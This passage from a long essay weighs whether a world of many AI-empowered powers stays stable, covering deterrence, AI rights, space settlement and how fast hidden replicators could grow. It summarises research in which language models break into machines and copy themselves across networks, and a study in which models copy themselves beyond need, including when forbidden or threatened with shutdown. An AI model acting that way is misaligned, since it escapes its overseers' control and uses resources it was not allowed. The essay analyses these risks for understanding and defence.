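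The holders might also build a new system together, with inspectors from every side present throughout, instead of reading each other's systems. But to hold members to the deal, the new system would have to be stronger than any member that wanted to leave. It would then be a singleton on questions of war and replication, as an all-powerful treaty inspectorate would be, even if each member kept its own territory and laws. A bargain can therefore preserve most of the variety of a plural world, but perhaps not its balance of power.

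### Trade, rights and better defences

In "AI rights for human safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using law to make peace profitable for both people and misaligned AI systems. They argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma by default, and that giving AI systems a right not to suffer needless harm would change little. They would instead give AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small trades over a long period, and each would lose the income from them if it attacked.

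This might work even if AI systems were better than people at everything. Salib gives the example of a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which never has enough chips. Suppose a chip can either find a million primes a day or control a repair robot. If people will do the repairs in return for a vaccine that takes as much computing to develop as finding a thousand primes, the system gains by hiring them, even though its robot would do the job better. Economists call this comparative advantage.

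Herd answered that new AI workers can be manufactured as needed. People would still have a comparative advantage, but the wage it earned them might fall below the cost of staying alive. He also expects AI systems with full property rights to end up owning nearly everything, and to respect human property only while they have to. He suggested giving rights to the first AGIs but not to unlimited copies, and perhaps capping their wealth. Salib replied that people could do well with a small share of a vastly richer economy, as South Korea has done by trading with richer countries.

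Trade has another weakness as a check on rival holders, because full physical replication would let each holder make everything it now gets from its partners. While a holder's hidden factories still need chips from outside, attacking others could cut off its own supply. It loses that reason for keeping the peace once its machines can produce their own chips.

Long-lived systems may care less about lost trade than one would expect, because control of the world would bring gains every year, as trade does. Patience would favor trade over an attack that brought only a one-time gain, but it makes lasting control more valuable too. A very patient system compares a normal year of peace with a normal year of sole control, and gives little weight to the losses from the war itself.

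Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change the technology that rival powers would fight with. Since 2023 he has promoted a programme he calls d/acc, in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. It would speed up inventions that protect people without giving anyone control over others, such as air filters that stop infections, early warning of epidemics, and software proven to lack certain flaws.

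Better defences reduce how much detection a deterrent needs. Suppose the others catch 70% of attacks during preparation, and defences defeat 70% of the rest. Only 9% of attacks then succeed. If the others punish every attacker that fails, this is just enough to make an attack with G = 10L unprofitable, even though each safeguard alone would stop only 70% of attacks.

Some defences would be hard to live with. If protection against engineered diseases meant staying in sealed buildings, voters might well prefer to inspect foreign laboratories, by force if necessary. Buterin's approach also works less well against weapons that nobody has thought of yet, which are the ones Herd is worried about.

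### Is a single power the natural outcome?

Many arguments about AI assume that one power will dominate. Richard Ngo suspects that this assumption seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. A planner who sees a danger can easily picture an authority that prevents it, but can't list in advance all the adjustments that many independent powers would make.

Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseen happened, the century would end with humanity extinct, greatly reduced in number, or under a single government. None of these came about, and people still disagree about why. One explanation is that progress in major weapons slowed, since nobody developed a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and leaders accepted that a nuclear war would have no winner. Another is that cooperation mattered more, such as the 1972 treaty that limited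 missile defences. AI may bring back rapid military progress, so the first explanation is much less reassuring about the future than the second.

The longer record is mixed. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648, and about seven countries, nearly all of them allies, cover the same territory today. That is a strong trend towards fewer powers, but still far from a single one. Naam, in *two ai futures to choose from*, argues that plural societies have been more resilient and done more for human welfare and freedom. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a singleton, because the case for one rests on thought experiments, while a century of history shows the danger of concentrated power. A reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would make nobody safer. The objection is fair, since none of the societies in Naam's history had citizens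 who could order a machine to build an army in secret.

Star systems suggest that the stability of a plural world may depend on how its powers are arranged. Astronomers know of systems with five or six stars, which last because the stars form close pairs separated by much larger distances. These systems contradict one commenter on Ngo's post, who argued that a plural world can't be stable because no solar system has five suns orbiting each other.

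Millidge's comparison is more useful because it identifies what a singleton would require. The leader has to improve so fast that its rivals can't catch up before it disables them. If its capability doubles every T months and its closest rival is D months behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(D/T) times as capable. A six-month lead makes it four times as capable if the doubling time is three months, and more than 60 million times as capable if the doubling time is one week. Millidge notes that training a successor system commonly takes three to six months, and that more chips and electricity take months or years to arrive. He also thinks the evidence suggests that AI research has diminishing returns, which would let rivals gradually close the gap. He leans weakly towards a future with many powers but calls any confident prediction foolhardy, and he expects the settlement of space to give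 one power another chance to win.

He also points out that AI safety precautions which stop a badly aligned system from taking over would stop a well-aligned one from removing its dangerous rivals, so they make a plural world more likely. A developer who builds a singleton has to get it right the first time, but in a plural world developers can learn from mistakes, because a faulty system wouldn't control everything and a better one could soon replace it.

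Even if plurality comes first, a singleton might eventually work better. Ngo describes centralised agents as more efficient and distributed ones as more robust. In *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), Millidge supposes that technology has solved the coordination problems of large organisations. Decentralisation would then keep two advantages, wider experimentation and better use of local knowledge, and he asks whether a singleton could reproduce these internally. Palladium expects any singleton to break up, because its factions would have no outside enemy to unite them. Plurality would then return, but Palladium also expects occasional wars between the factions.

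### Herd's rejoinder

When another writer used the attacker's dilemma to argue that a world of many powers could stay stable, Herd welcomed the argument but thought it would fail once AI systems were far more intelligent than people. He wrote that deterrence depends on victims surviving an attack, being able to punish the attacker, and having a finite area to watch. An owner who hides and multiplies its factories underground or in space, as in Herd's original argument, moves beyond that area. Retaliation also matters less to a more ruthless owner, provided that the system, its backups and perhaps a few favoured people survive.

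In the deterrence formula, leaving the field lowers q because nobody is watching, and it lowers L because the punishment misses most of what the attacker values. For the holder that values victory at 110, peace at 10 and ruin at 0, a failed attack means a loss of 10. If hidden backups leave it with 8 instead of 0, that loss shrinks to 2, and the q needed to deter it rises from 91% to 98%.

Herd allows that deterrence might work while AI systems are closer to human ability, and might last if the holders agreed to prevent anything more powerful. Resolving the disagreement about the period after that would largely require evidence about physical limits: how many years a hidden factory needs before it can threaten the other holders, how small a site sensors can find underground or among the asteroids, and whether the other holders could reach and destroy it in time. It would also require evidence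 about surprise attacks, because the victims can punish an attacker only if enough of their forces survive the first blow.

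## Whether spreading across space makes civilisation safer

Rivals who can't keep each other in check forever could move apart. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, have argued that settling other worlds would help humanity survive. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, cites all three in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), but concludes that settlement could make annihilation more likely. Much of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would spread beyond the world where it started.

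### Many worlds as insurance

Suppose every world has a 10% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on it, and that these disasters strike independently. A civilisation that stays on Earth has a 10% chance of dying out within a century, while one with three self-sufficient worlds has a 0.1% chance. If it loses one or two worlds, the survivors can resettle them.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković (2018) defends this reasoning by saying that "uniqueness is always more fragile than multiplicity". He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction has about a one in a hundred million chance of hitting Earth each year. The Sun should leave Earth habitable for roughly another billion years. At the estimated rate, the expected number of such impacts in that time is ten, and the chance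 that none occur is about one in 22,000. People who stayed on Earth could learn to deflect asteroids, but they would have to keep doing it, and they would face other natural dangers too.

Al Globus, an advocate of space settlement, argues in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that settlers could repopulate Earth after a nuclear war and restock it with species they had preserved. He also proposes putting dangerous research in laboratories isolated by thousands of kilometres of vacuum, and destroying any that lost control of their work.

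All this requires settlements that can survive without Earth, at least for a while. One reader of Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) pointed out that people on another planet would need technology at least as good as today's to stay alive, and might depend on Earth's factories for a long time. Another replied that a colony could be useful without being fully independent, as long as it could outlast a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth.

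### Dangers that travel

If a disaster can spread between worlds, each new settlement can make civilisation less safe, because it is another place where the disaster could begin. Suppose that each of the three worlds has an independent 10% chance per century of releasing a self-replicator that destroys all three. The chance of losing everything in a given century is then about 27%, compared with 10% for a civilisation with only one world.

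Jordan Stone makes this argument on a galactic scale in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). The essay borrows a scenario from the novelist Charlie Stross, in which somebody sends out one von Neumann probe programmed to build lasers and fire on any planet that shows signs of technology. Stone also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light. Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible, and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilisation at 75%. The 75% figure is a personal guess with no model behind it, as Stone acknowledges.

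The political scientist Daniel Deudney had made a related argument in *Dark Skies* (2020), a book-length case against settling space. One of his six main threats is "monster multiplication", meaning that as more teams develop more technologies, they will create more unforeseen dangers. Globus concedes the point but says it was equally true when people started making flint arrowheads. He adds that an unforeseen danger would have to be much bigger to wipe out every settlement than to wipe out Earth alone. That answers Deudney for most dangers, but a self-replicator can start small and grow until it threatens every settlement. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney also argues that Earth couldn't stop distant colonies from building unfriendly AI.

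Torres expects settlers on different worlds to change their bodies, minds and cultures until they can barely understand each other, and each group to arm itself for fear of the rest. On Earth, people avoid this by setting up a government that can enforce the peace. Torres argues that distance would make such control hard in space, because a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to get back. Like Herd, Torres doubts that deterrence can work when there are so many powers that a victim might not know which one attacked it.

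These difficulties depend on scale. Ćirković complains that Torres treats a colony on Mars and an empire across the Galaxy alike. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. He does not expect any of the consequences that Torres describes until distances reach thousands of light-years. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, accepts that expansion carries strategic risks but finds no compelling case against it and no obviously less risky path into the future. Most of the worries he discusses, such as asteroids used as weapons and a war between Earth and Mars, belong to the solar system, where powers are close enough both to inspect and to attack each other.

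Ćirković thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. They would know the territory and have their forces and supplies at hand, while an invader would have to bring everything across light-years. Plunder would be pointless, since the invader could exploit billions of undefended stars instead. He also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of over 3,000 Suns into energy.

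A self-replicator avoids much of this because it only has to reach the places where people live, not scatter any stars, and it can build its forces from whatever it finds on the way. Ćirković's billions of undefended stars would be its supply bases. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galactic civilisation is a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale, so a self-replicator need not be after plunder.

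However, defenders can also use replicating machines, and they start with whole settled systems. One of Rendall's readers doubted that laser weapons would work at long range, citing an estimate that they are effective only within about one light-second of a target that can dodge. A more distant laser would need an enormous lens, which defenders could see and attack while it was being built.

In 2025, Stone answered this kind of objection by saying that a probe could observe any defence and redesign itself to defeat it, but admitted to holding a minority view. The follow-up essay, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), is more optimistic about defence and describes hostile replicators as potentially easy to stop unless somebody releases them in uninhabited space, where they can grow first. The 75% guess therefore probably overstates the danger to a well-defended settlement, and the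 main concern is still the hidden factory.

### Adding up the chances

Stone considers disaster effectively certain in the long run because small chances accumulate. Let p be the chance that one holder causes a civilisation-ending catastrophe in a given year. It gets through the year without causing one with probability 1 − p. If every holder has the same chance, and what happens to one holder in one year doesn't affect any other holder or year, then N holders all get through t years with probability (1 − p)^(N×t). The chance of catastrophe is therefore

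P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×t)

For p = 0.1%, the formula gives:

| Holders | 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 9 | 9% | 36% | 83% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

Stone imagines a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent star systems. For just a hundred million of them to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk from each would have to be below about seven in a quadrillion.

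The value of p is the chance that a holder starts something terrible and nobody stops it. Suppose that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous replicator, but the others stop 99 of every 100 releases. Then p is only 0.001%, and the chance of catastrophe among a hundred holders over 50 years falls from 99% to 5%. Adding settlements raises N but also lowers p if they help to catch replicators, so the formula alone is not enough to tell whether they make a civilisation safer.

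Independence is a doubtful assumption, because some facts are the same for everybody. If physics and engineering favour the defender so strongly that no self-replicator can end a galactic civilisation, then neither one holder nor a billion could do it. Stone's own guess is a 25% chance that this is true, which would limit the probability that self-replicators ever end such a civilisation to 75%, however long one waits.

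Stone believes that the essay's ten dangers together make a real threat extremely likely. Multiplying the guesses for each danger as if they were independent leaves less than a 1% chance that all ten are impossible or survivable. But three of the highest guesses, for self-replicating machines, artificial superintelligence and hostile aliens, depend heavily on the belief that attackers will eventually beat any defence. Without those three, the chance that the other seven are all impossible or survivable rises to about 26%. Much of the remaining danger comes from vacuum decay, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

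### Whether the risk can fall fast enough

The formula also assumes that risk stays constant. A risk of 1% that halves every year, as in the earlier example, makes disaster unlikely, but a civilisation might start from a higher risk and reduce it more slowly. Suppose that it faces a catastrophe rate of 10% a year at first, and that the rate falls smoothly by half every decade. The total over all future time is finite:

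0.10 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

The chance of permanent survival is e^(−1.44), or about 24%. It would be 49% if the rate halved every five years and 6% if it halved every twenty. If the rate stayed level for ten years at a time and then halved, the chance would be about 13%.

A falling risk can still add up to certain disaster if it falls too slowly. If the rate were 10% divided by the number of years elapsed, it would eventually become tiny, but its sum over time would grow without limit. Expansion means the risk per star has to fall faster. A civilisation that spreads at a steady speed in every direction has eight times as many stars each time its age doubles, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The risk per star therefore has to fall more than sixteenfold with each doubling, at least until the civilisation runs out of new stars to settle.

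In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that it is probably false that humanity is passing through a dangerous period after which risk will drop. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what would lower the risk and keep it low.

An authority might reach each world before anyone there can build a dangerous replicator. A reader told Stone that superintelligent AI would almost certainly come before an interstellar civilisation and would control what people could build in it. The number of independent holders would then be close to one, however many worlds people settled. Stone replied that the first ships might leave before such a system existed. Stone's own remedy is a government that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them, with enough surveillance to detect every dangerous project. This is a singleton, and Ćirković objects to such control on moral grounds,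 arguing that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to suppress diversity and that people would become more diverse even if they stayed on Earth.

Risk might also fall because inventors run out of new weapons. Tyre's argument that each generation of AI systems could upset the balance holds only if there is always more to discover. Stone listed 100 threats to Earth from space by decade of discovery, and the rate of discovery seems to have peaked. But Stone warns that much more intelligent AI could raise it again, and guesses that over half of all galaxy-ending dangers are still unknown. An end to discovery would help only if it left defenders with the advantage. If it left attackers with a weapon that nobody could stop, the risk might settle at a constant level, and the formula does predict eventual disaster when risk is constant.

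A third reason, from Ćirković, is that our descendants may be more peaceful. He traces aggression and territorial behaviour to natural selection, and expects beings who no longer evolve biologically to lose them. But Hanson's model of settlers competing at the frontier suggests that selection could return in another form. Even if Ćirković is right about most of our descendants, the few exceptions matter more than the average. A hundred holders with a yearly risk of 0.1% each create a total risk of about 10% a year. If ninety-nine became perfectly safe while the last rose to 1%, the total would fall to 1% a year and stay there for as long as that holder survived unrestrained.

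Halving the risk every decade would cut it from 10% a year to about 0.01% a year within a century. That seems achievable if the powers build strong defences early and can restrain their worst member. It seems much less likely if the civilisation keeps adding settlements it can't see or reach.

### Scattering and hiding

A civilisation might survive without reducing the risk of disaster if some of its members are out of its reach. Rendall expects some settlers to leave for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others specifically to preserve humanity. They could refuse all contact to keep out hostile AI, computer viruses and dangerous ideologies. Rendall doesn't expect perfect isolation, since even totalitarian states failed to stop people listening to foreign radio, but only a few such settlements would have to survive.

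Small chances then add up in the settlers' favour. If each of n refuges has an independent chance h of escaping, at least one survives with probability

1 − (1 − h)^n

If h is only 5%, fifty refuges give a 92% chance that at least one survives. This again assumes that the refuges survive or fail independently. An attacker's method for finding one refuge, such as looking for waste heat, may reveal all fifty.

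Refusing to listen does not protect a settlement from a machine that physically reaches it. One of Rendall's readers pointed out that sending a killer probe a long distance would be far easier than sending human colonists. Ellery's 424 billion probes would be enough to visit every star in the Galaxy, by most estimates of how many there are. Rendall replied that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down harmless hermits, and that a watchful settlement would have time to prepare. The first point is weak against a replicator that tries to use all available matter, because it would destroy the hermits even if it had no interest in them. The second doesn't apply to hermits who have given up modern technology, because they would not detect an approaching probe.

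Running away has similar limits. Suppose that refugees leave at half the speed of light and a pursuer sets out a century later at 60% of it. The pursuer catches them 500 years after it sets out, about 300 light-years from home. If it only matches their speed, it can't catch them on the way, but it arrives a century after they stop. Lasting safety would require settling galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe puts the two sides out of each other's reach. Refugees who settle nearer depend on the pursuer losing track of them or on having defences ready when it arrives.

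Hiding also conflicts with inspection. From outside, a refuge that refuses all contact looks the same as a site where a rogue holder is building an army. If the other powers insist on inspecting the refuge, they will know where it is, and so may anyone who steals their records. If they exempt refuges from inspection, a rogue holder can avoid it by claiming that its site is a refuge.

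## How fast a hidden replicator could grow

A rogue holder that passes its site off as a refuge gains only time, and what it can do with that time depends on how fast its machines multiply. In controlled tests of software replication, a system takes about an hour to make a copy. For self-replicating factories there are only designs and estimates, several of which give a doubling time of about a year.

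### Can an AI system copy itself?

The simplest test of self-replication is to give a system access to a second machine and tell it to replicate. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports this test on 32 language models. Each model used the same general-purpose harness, received no instructions on how to proceed, and had ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if a separate copy was running and answering queries at the end. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters. With only ten attempts per model, a result of 70% is consistent with a true rate between about 40% and 90%, so the trend is more reliable than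 the exact figures.

RepliBench, the British set of tests, scores the separate skills instead. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. That score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so a model can reach 50% by succeeding on 6.7% of single tries. At that rate, a system would complete four such tasks in a row, without retrying any, about once in 50,000 attempts.

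In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in one run, from the break-in to a copy that answered queries. The Qwen models in the table come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download their weights.

| Model | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
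| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their own weights were on their developers' servers, where the models couldn't reach them.

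The figures that exclude refusals are the better guide to what a determined holder could do, since the owner of an open model can remove its safety training. In those figures, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 each broke in and found the files they needed in 35 of 36 runs. Opus 4 moved the weights across in only 8 runs and had a working copy in 2, while Opus 4.6 finished with 29 working copies. Most of the improvement was therefore in moving and installing a large model, which is the part that a holder with its own computers needs.

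Palisade also tested whether the copies could make copies. The team started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each.

If every copy kept copying at that rate, there would be over 100 million within a day. Growth would still be fast if most attempts failed. If each copy makes one attempt per hour and one in three succeeds, the population doubles every 2.4 hours. At a success rate of 6%, which Qwen3.5-122B achieved at the third step of a similar chain, it doubles every 12 hours. These figures assume that nobody removes any copies and that there is always another suitable machine to copy to.

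Palisade supplied those machines, each with a known address, one deliberately easy weakness, no defences, and chips powerful enough to run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips and that current open models can break into.

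### Slower spread on more ordinary machines

A larger test produced much slower growth. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI system could spread through a mixed network of servers, office computers and household devices. They built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, around an open model that runs on a single graphics chip. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. After a week it had spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of descent was seven generations.

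Growing from one machine to about 21 takes 4.4 doublings, so the worm's average doubling time over the week was 1.6 days. That is about forty times as long as one step of Palisade's chain. The worm may have doubled faster early in the week, since growth in a network of 33 machines must slow as the easy targets run out. Many infected machines had no chip that could run the model, so they sent their queries to infected machines that had one. Counting infected machines therefore overstates the number of complete self-replicators.

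A worm that could run on cheap household devices would have many more targets. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think a replicator of this kind might take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in two months.

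This forecast is less certain than Palisade's measurements. The researchers removed some security steps from their tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran on other hardware. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic has also stressed that it did not demonstrate a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

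### Copying without an order

In all these tests, people set the system to spread. By contrast, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models the job of running an online service and did not mention replication. In one setting, demand rose until the service became too slow, and a model could fix this by starting more copies of itself. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten trials, but only Qwen started more copies than it needed, and it did so every time. In the other setting, an automatic process kept shutting copies down, and Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials while Qwen-2.5-72b did so in none.

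The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* report gives what appear to be the same results for the second setting. Eleven of the 21 models made too many copies at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash started 90 copies over its ten trials. These results are less alarming than they sound, because the instructions told each model to keep the service available, and starting copies was an obvious way to do that. Also, for models such as Claude and Gemini, only the agent program multiplied, because the weights stayed on the developers' servers.

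Some of the more detailed conclusions rest on very little evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that a threat of shutdown can override a prohibition. Their example is OpenAI's o4-mini, which copied itself in two of ten trials when it was forbidden to use the cluster's resources, and in three of ten when it was also threatened with shutdown. A difference of one trial could easily be chance. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning restrains copying, but in the setting with shutdowns, the two publications give opposite figures for Qwen3-32b with and without such reasoning.

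According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, although measured replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Current evidence for rapid growth is therefore much stronger for systems whose owners order them to replicate than for systems that would have to start by themselves, as in METR's rogue replication scenario.

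### Copies need chips

A holder can't gain computing power just by copying a program. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 advanced chips and each copy of its model needs two, as Qwen3.5-122B did in Palisade's tests. The site has room for 5,000 copies, and at 54 minutes per doubling, a single copy fills it in about 11 hours. Cutting the copying time to one minute would save less than half a day in a contest that may last for years. Once the site is full, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips and electricity, or as fast as engineers can make the model smaller.

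A system that steals computers is also limited by the number of suitable machines it can break into. The most capable models can run on the fewest machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites one expert who said that something as powerful as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could not currently replicate because it needs so many resources. Household devices are far more numerous, but only small models fit on them. A rogue system could therefore spread widely in a few weeks and still control little of the world's computing power. To keep growing, it or its owner would eventually have to build more computing capacity.

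### Factories that build factories

The 1980 NASA summer study described a seed factory of about 100 tonnes that would be delivered to the Moon and build a copy of itself in a year. It would have to produce about 270 kilograms of finished machinery a day, which is not much for an ordinary factory. The difficulty is the variety of parts, since the 100 tonnes have to include the equipment for making every part of every machine.

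Philip Metzger, a physicist then at NASA, and his colleagues proposed launching a "sub-replicating" system, which can make only some of its own parts, and letting it evolve towards full self-replication as its products improve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes two versions of the plan. The first sends 41 tonnes of equipment to the Moon, where the industry grows as fast as its manufacturing allows. The second sends only 12 tonnes and produces an industry a hundred times smaller, which delays its benefits by eight years. Growing a hundredfold takes 6.6 doublings, so an eight-year delay implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years.

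Clark estimates that launching either version on SpaceX's Starship rocket would cost between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion at list prices. Governments and the largest companies could afford that, but the "teenagers and other malcontents" whom Herd worries about could not. A seed on Earth would cost far less to deliver because it needs no rocket.

The research group Forethought estimated a similar doubling time for industry on Earth. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI systems did all the thinking and robots did all the manual work, factories and robots could reproduce about once a year with current physical technology. Forethought thinks nanotechnology, or machines that build things on a very small scale, might eventually replicate in days or weeks.

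The agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has tested any of these figures, and the NASA study's year was a design target. Forethought's estimate also describes a whole economy, including mines, refineries, chip plants and the trade between them. A disused mine with some robots in it doesn't contain such an economy, and its owner can't order missing parts openly.

### The parts a hidden factory would lack

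Chips are the hardest parts to make on site. The most advanced ones require extremely pure chemicals, many precise machines, and lithography equipment that only one company, ASML, sells. Ellery has proposed controlling lunar machines with vacuum tubes, which are easier than transistors to make from lunar materials. Such circuits might steer a digger or run a furnace. But storing a model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take over 400 billion tubes, even if each tube held one bit.

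A hidden factory might therefore make simple controllers itself and import advanced chips for the AI that directs the work. Chips are light and easy to store, so a holder could bring a large stock at the start. If each factory needs one set of chips and the first arrives with k spare sets, the number of factories can double until it reaches k + 1, which takes

T × log₂(k + 1)

With a doubling time of one year, 1,023 spare sets are enough for ten years of growth. Another 1,024 sets allow only one more year, because the factories use as many chips in the eleventh year as in the first ten combined.

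If the holder then smuggles in a hundred sets a year, it can add a hundred factories a year. It would have 1,124 factories after eleven years instead of 2,048, and 2,024 after twenty years instead of about a million. Growth is now linear, and controls on the chip trade can keep it slow even if nobody knows where the factories are.

The holder could escape this limit by making its own chips, perhaps older designs that need simpler equipment. It would have to grow large first, because even a plant that makes older chips relies on many specialised suppliers. It might also learn to do the same work with fewer chips, which would make its stock last longer. Either would restore exponential growth, at least for a while, and the other holders couldn't rule out either.

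### How long catching up takes

Suppose now that the hidden factory has solved all these problems. Its capacity at the start is a fraction f of its rivals' combined capacity. It doubles every Tr years and they double every Td years. After t years the ratio between them is

f × 2^(t/Tr) / 2^(t/Td)

The two sides are equal when this reaches 1, which happens after

t = log₂(1/f) / (1/Tr − 1/Td)

The numerator is how many doublings the hidden factory is behind its rivals, and the denominator is how many doublings it gains on them each year. If Td ≤ Tr, the factory never catches up.

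Let f be one millionth. The world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, so, measured by electricity, this is a site that uses 3.5 megawatts, about as much as one large wind turbine delivers at full output. The seed is then about 20 doublings behind. If it doubles every year, it catches up in 20 years when its rivals stand still and in 40 when they double every two years:

| Rivals' doubling time | f = one thousandth | f = one millionth | f = one billionth |
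|---|---|---|---|
| They stand still | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 4 years | 13 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
| 1.1 years | 110 years | 219 years | 329 years |
| 1 year | never | never | never |

How soon a seed catches up with its rivals depends less on its size than on how much faster it grows. If the seed doubles every year and its rivals don't grow, starting a thousand times larger lets it catch up ten years sooner. For a seed that starts at one millionth of its rivals' size, shortening the rivals' doubling time from two years to 1.1 delays this by almost 180 years. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year today, which means it doubles only every 23 years. The same seed would catch up with an economy growing at that rate in about 21 years, almost as soon as if the economy didn't grow.

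Hiding therefore helps most when rivals restrain themselves. If everyone is expanding as fast as possible, a hidden factory would probably double more slowly than the others, because it can't trade freely, has to limit its heat and traffic, and is too small for many efficient processes. Suppose instead that it still grows faster than its rivals, which double every two years, but secrecy lengthens its doubling time from one year to 18 months. It would then need 120 years to catch up instead of 40. If its rivals had stopped expanding under an agreement, the same factory would catch up in 30 years.

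Any agreement to limit growth gives a hidden replicator time to catch up with the agreement's members, though they can reduce this risk by staying ready to expand again. Suppose the members stand still for 15 years, then discover a replicator that began at one millionth of their capacity and has doubled every year, reaching 3.3% of their capacity. If they can immediately resume doubling every year, it stays at 3.3%. If they take two years to restart, it grows to 13%. An agreement that lets members keep idle factories and trained robots in reserve is therefore safer in this respect than one that makes them dismantle everything.

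An attacker may also not need parity. Herd's argument depends on a weapon that lets a small force win, and an attacker with such a weapon might need only 1% of its rivals' capacity. The hidden factory would then need 6.6 fewer doublings. That shortens the time from 20 years to about 13 if the rivals' capacity stays constant, and from 40 to about 27 if it doubles every two years.

A technical breakthrough could shorten the wait far more. Suppose that a seed one millionth the size of its rivals doubles every year for ten years while they double every two years. It gains five doublings on them and is still 15 behind. If it then develops machines that double every two weeks, in line with Forethought's guess about nanotechnology, it closes the remaining gap in seven months. Rivals who had observed its growth over the first ten years would have expected this to take another thirty years.

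The rivals are more likely to make such a breakthrough first, since they can run many more experiments, unless the hidden site's AI systems are much more capable than theirs. If both sides found the new technology at the same time and used it fully, they would double at the same rate and the gap would stop closing. With a doubling time of two weeks, a six-month lead would give the hidden factory almost 13 doublings. The worst case for the rivals is that everyone knows how to build the faster machines but only the hidden holder ignores an agreement not to build them. If the rivals did not grow, a seed one millionth their size would catch up in about 40 weeks at that doubling time.

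## Detecting a rogue replicator on Earth

A hidden factory may need decades to catch up with its rivals. Whether they find it before then depends on what traces it leaves and who is looking for those traces.

### Heat, power, rock and chips

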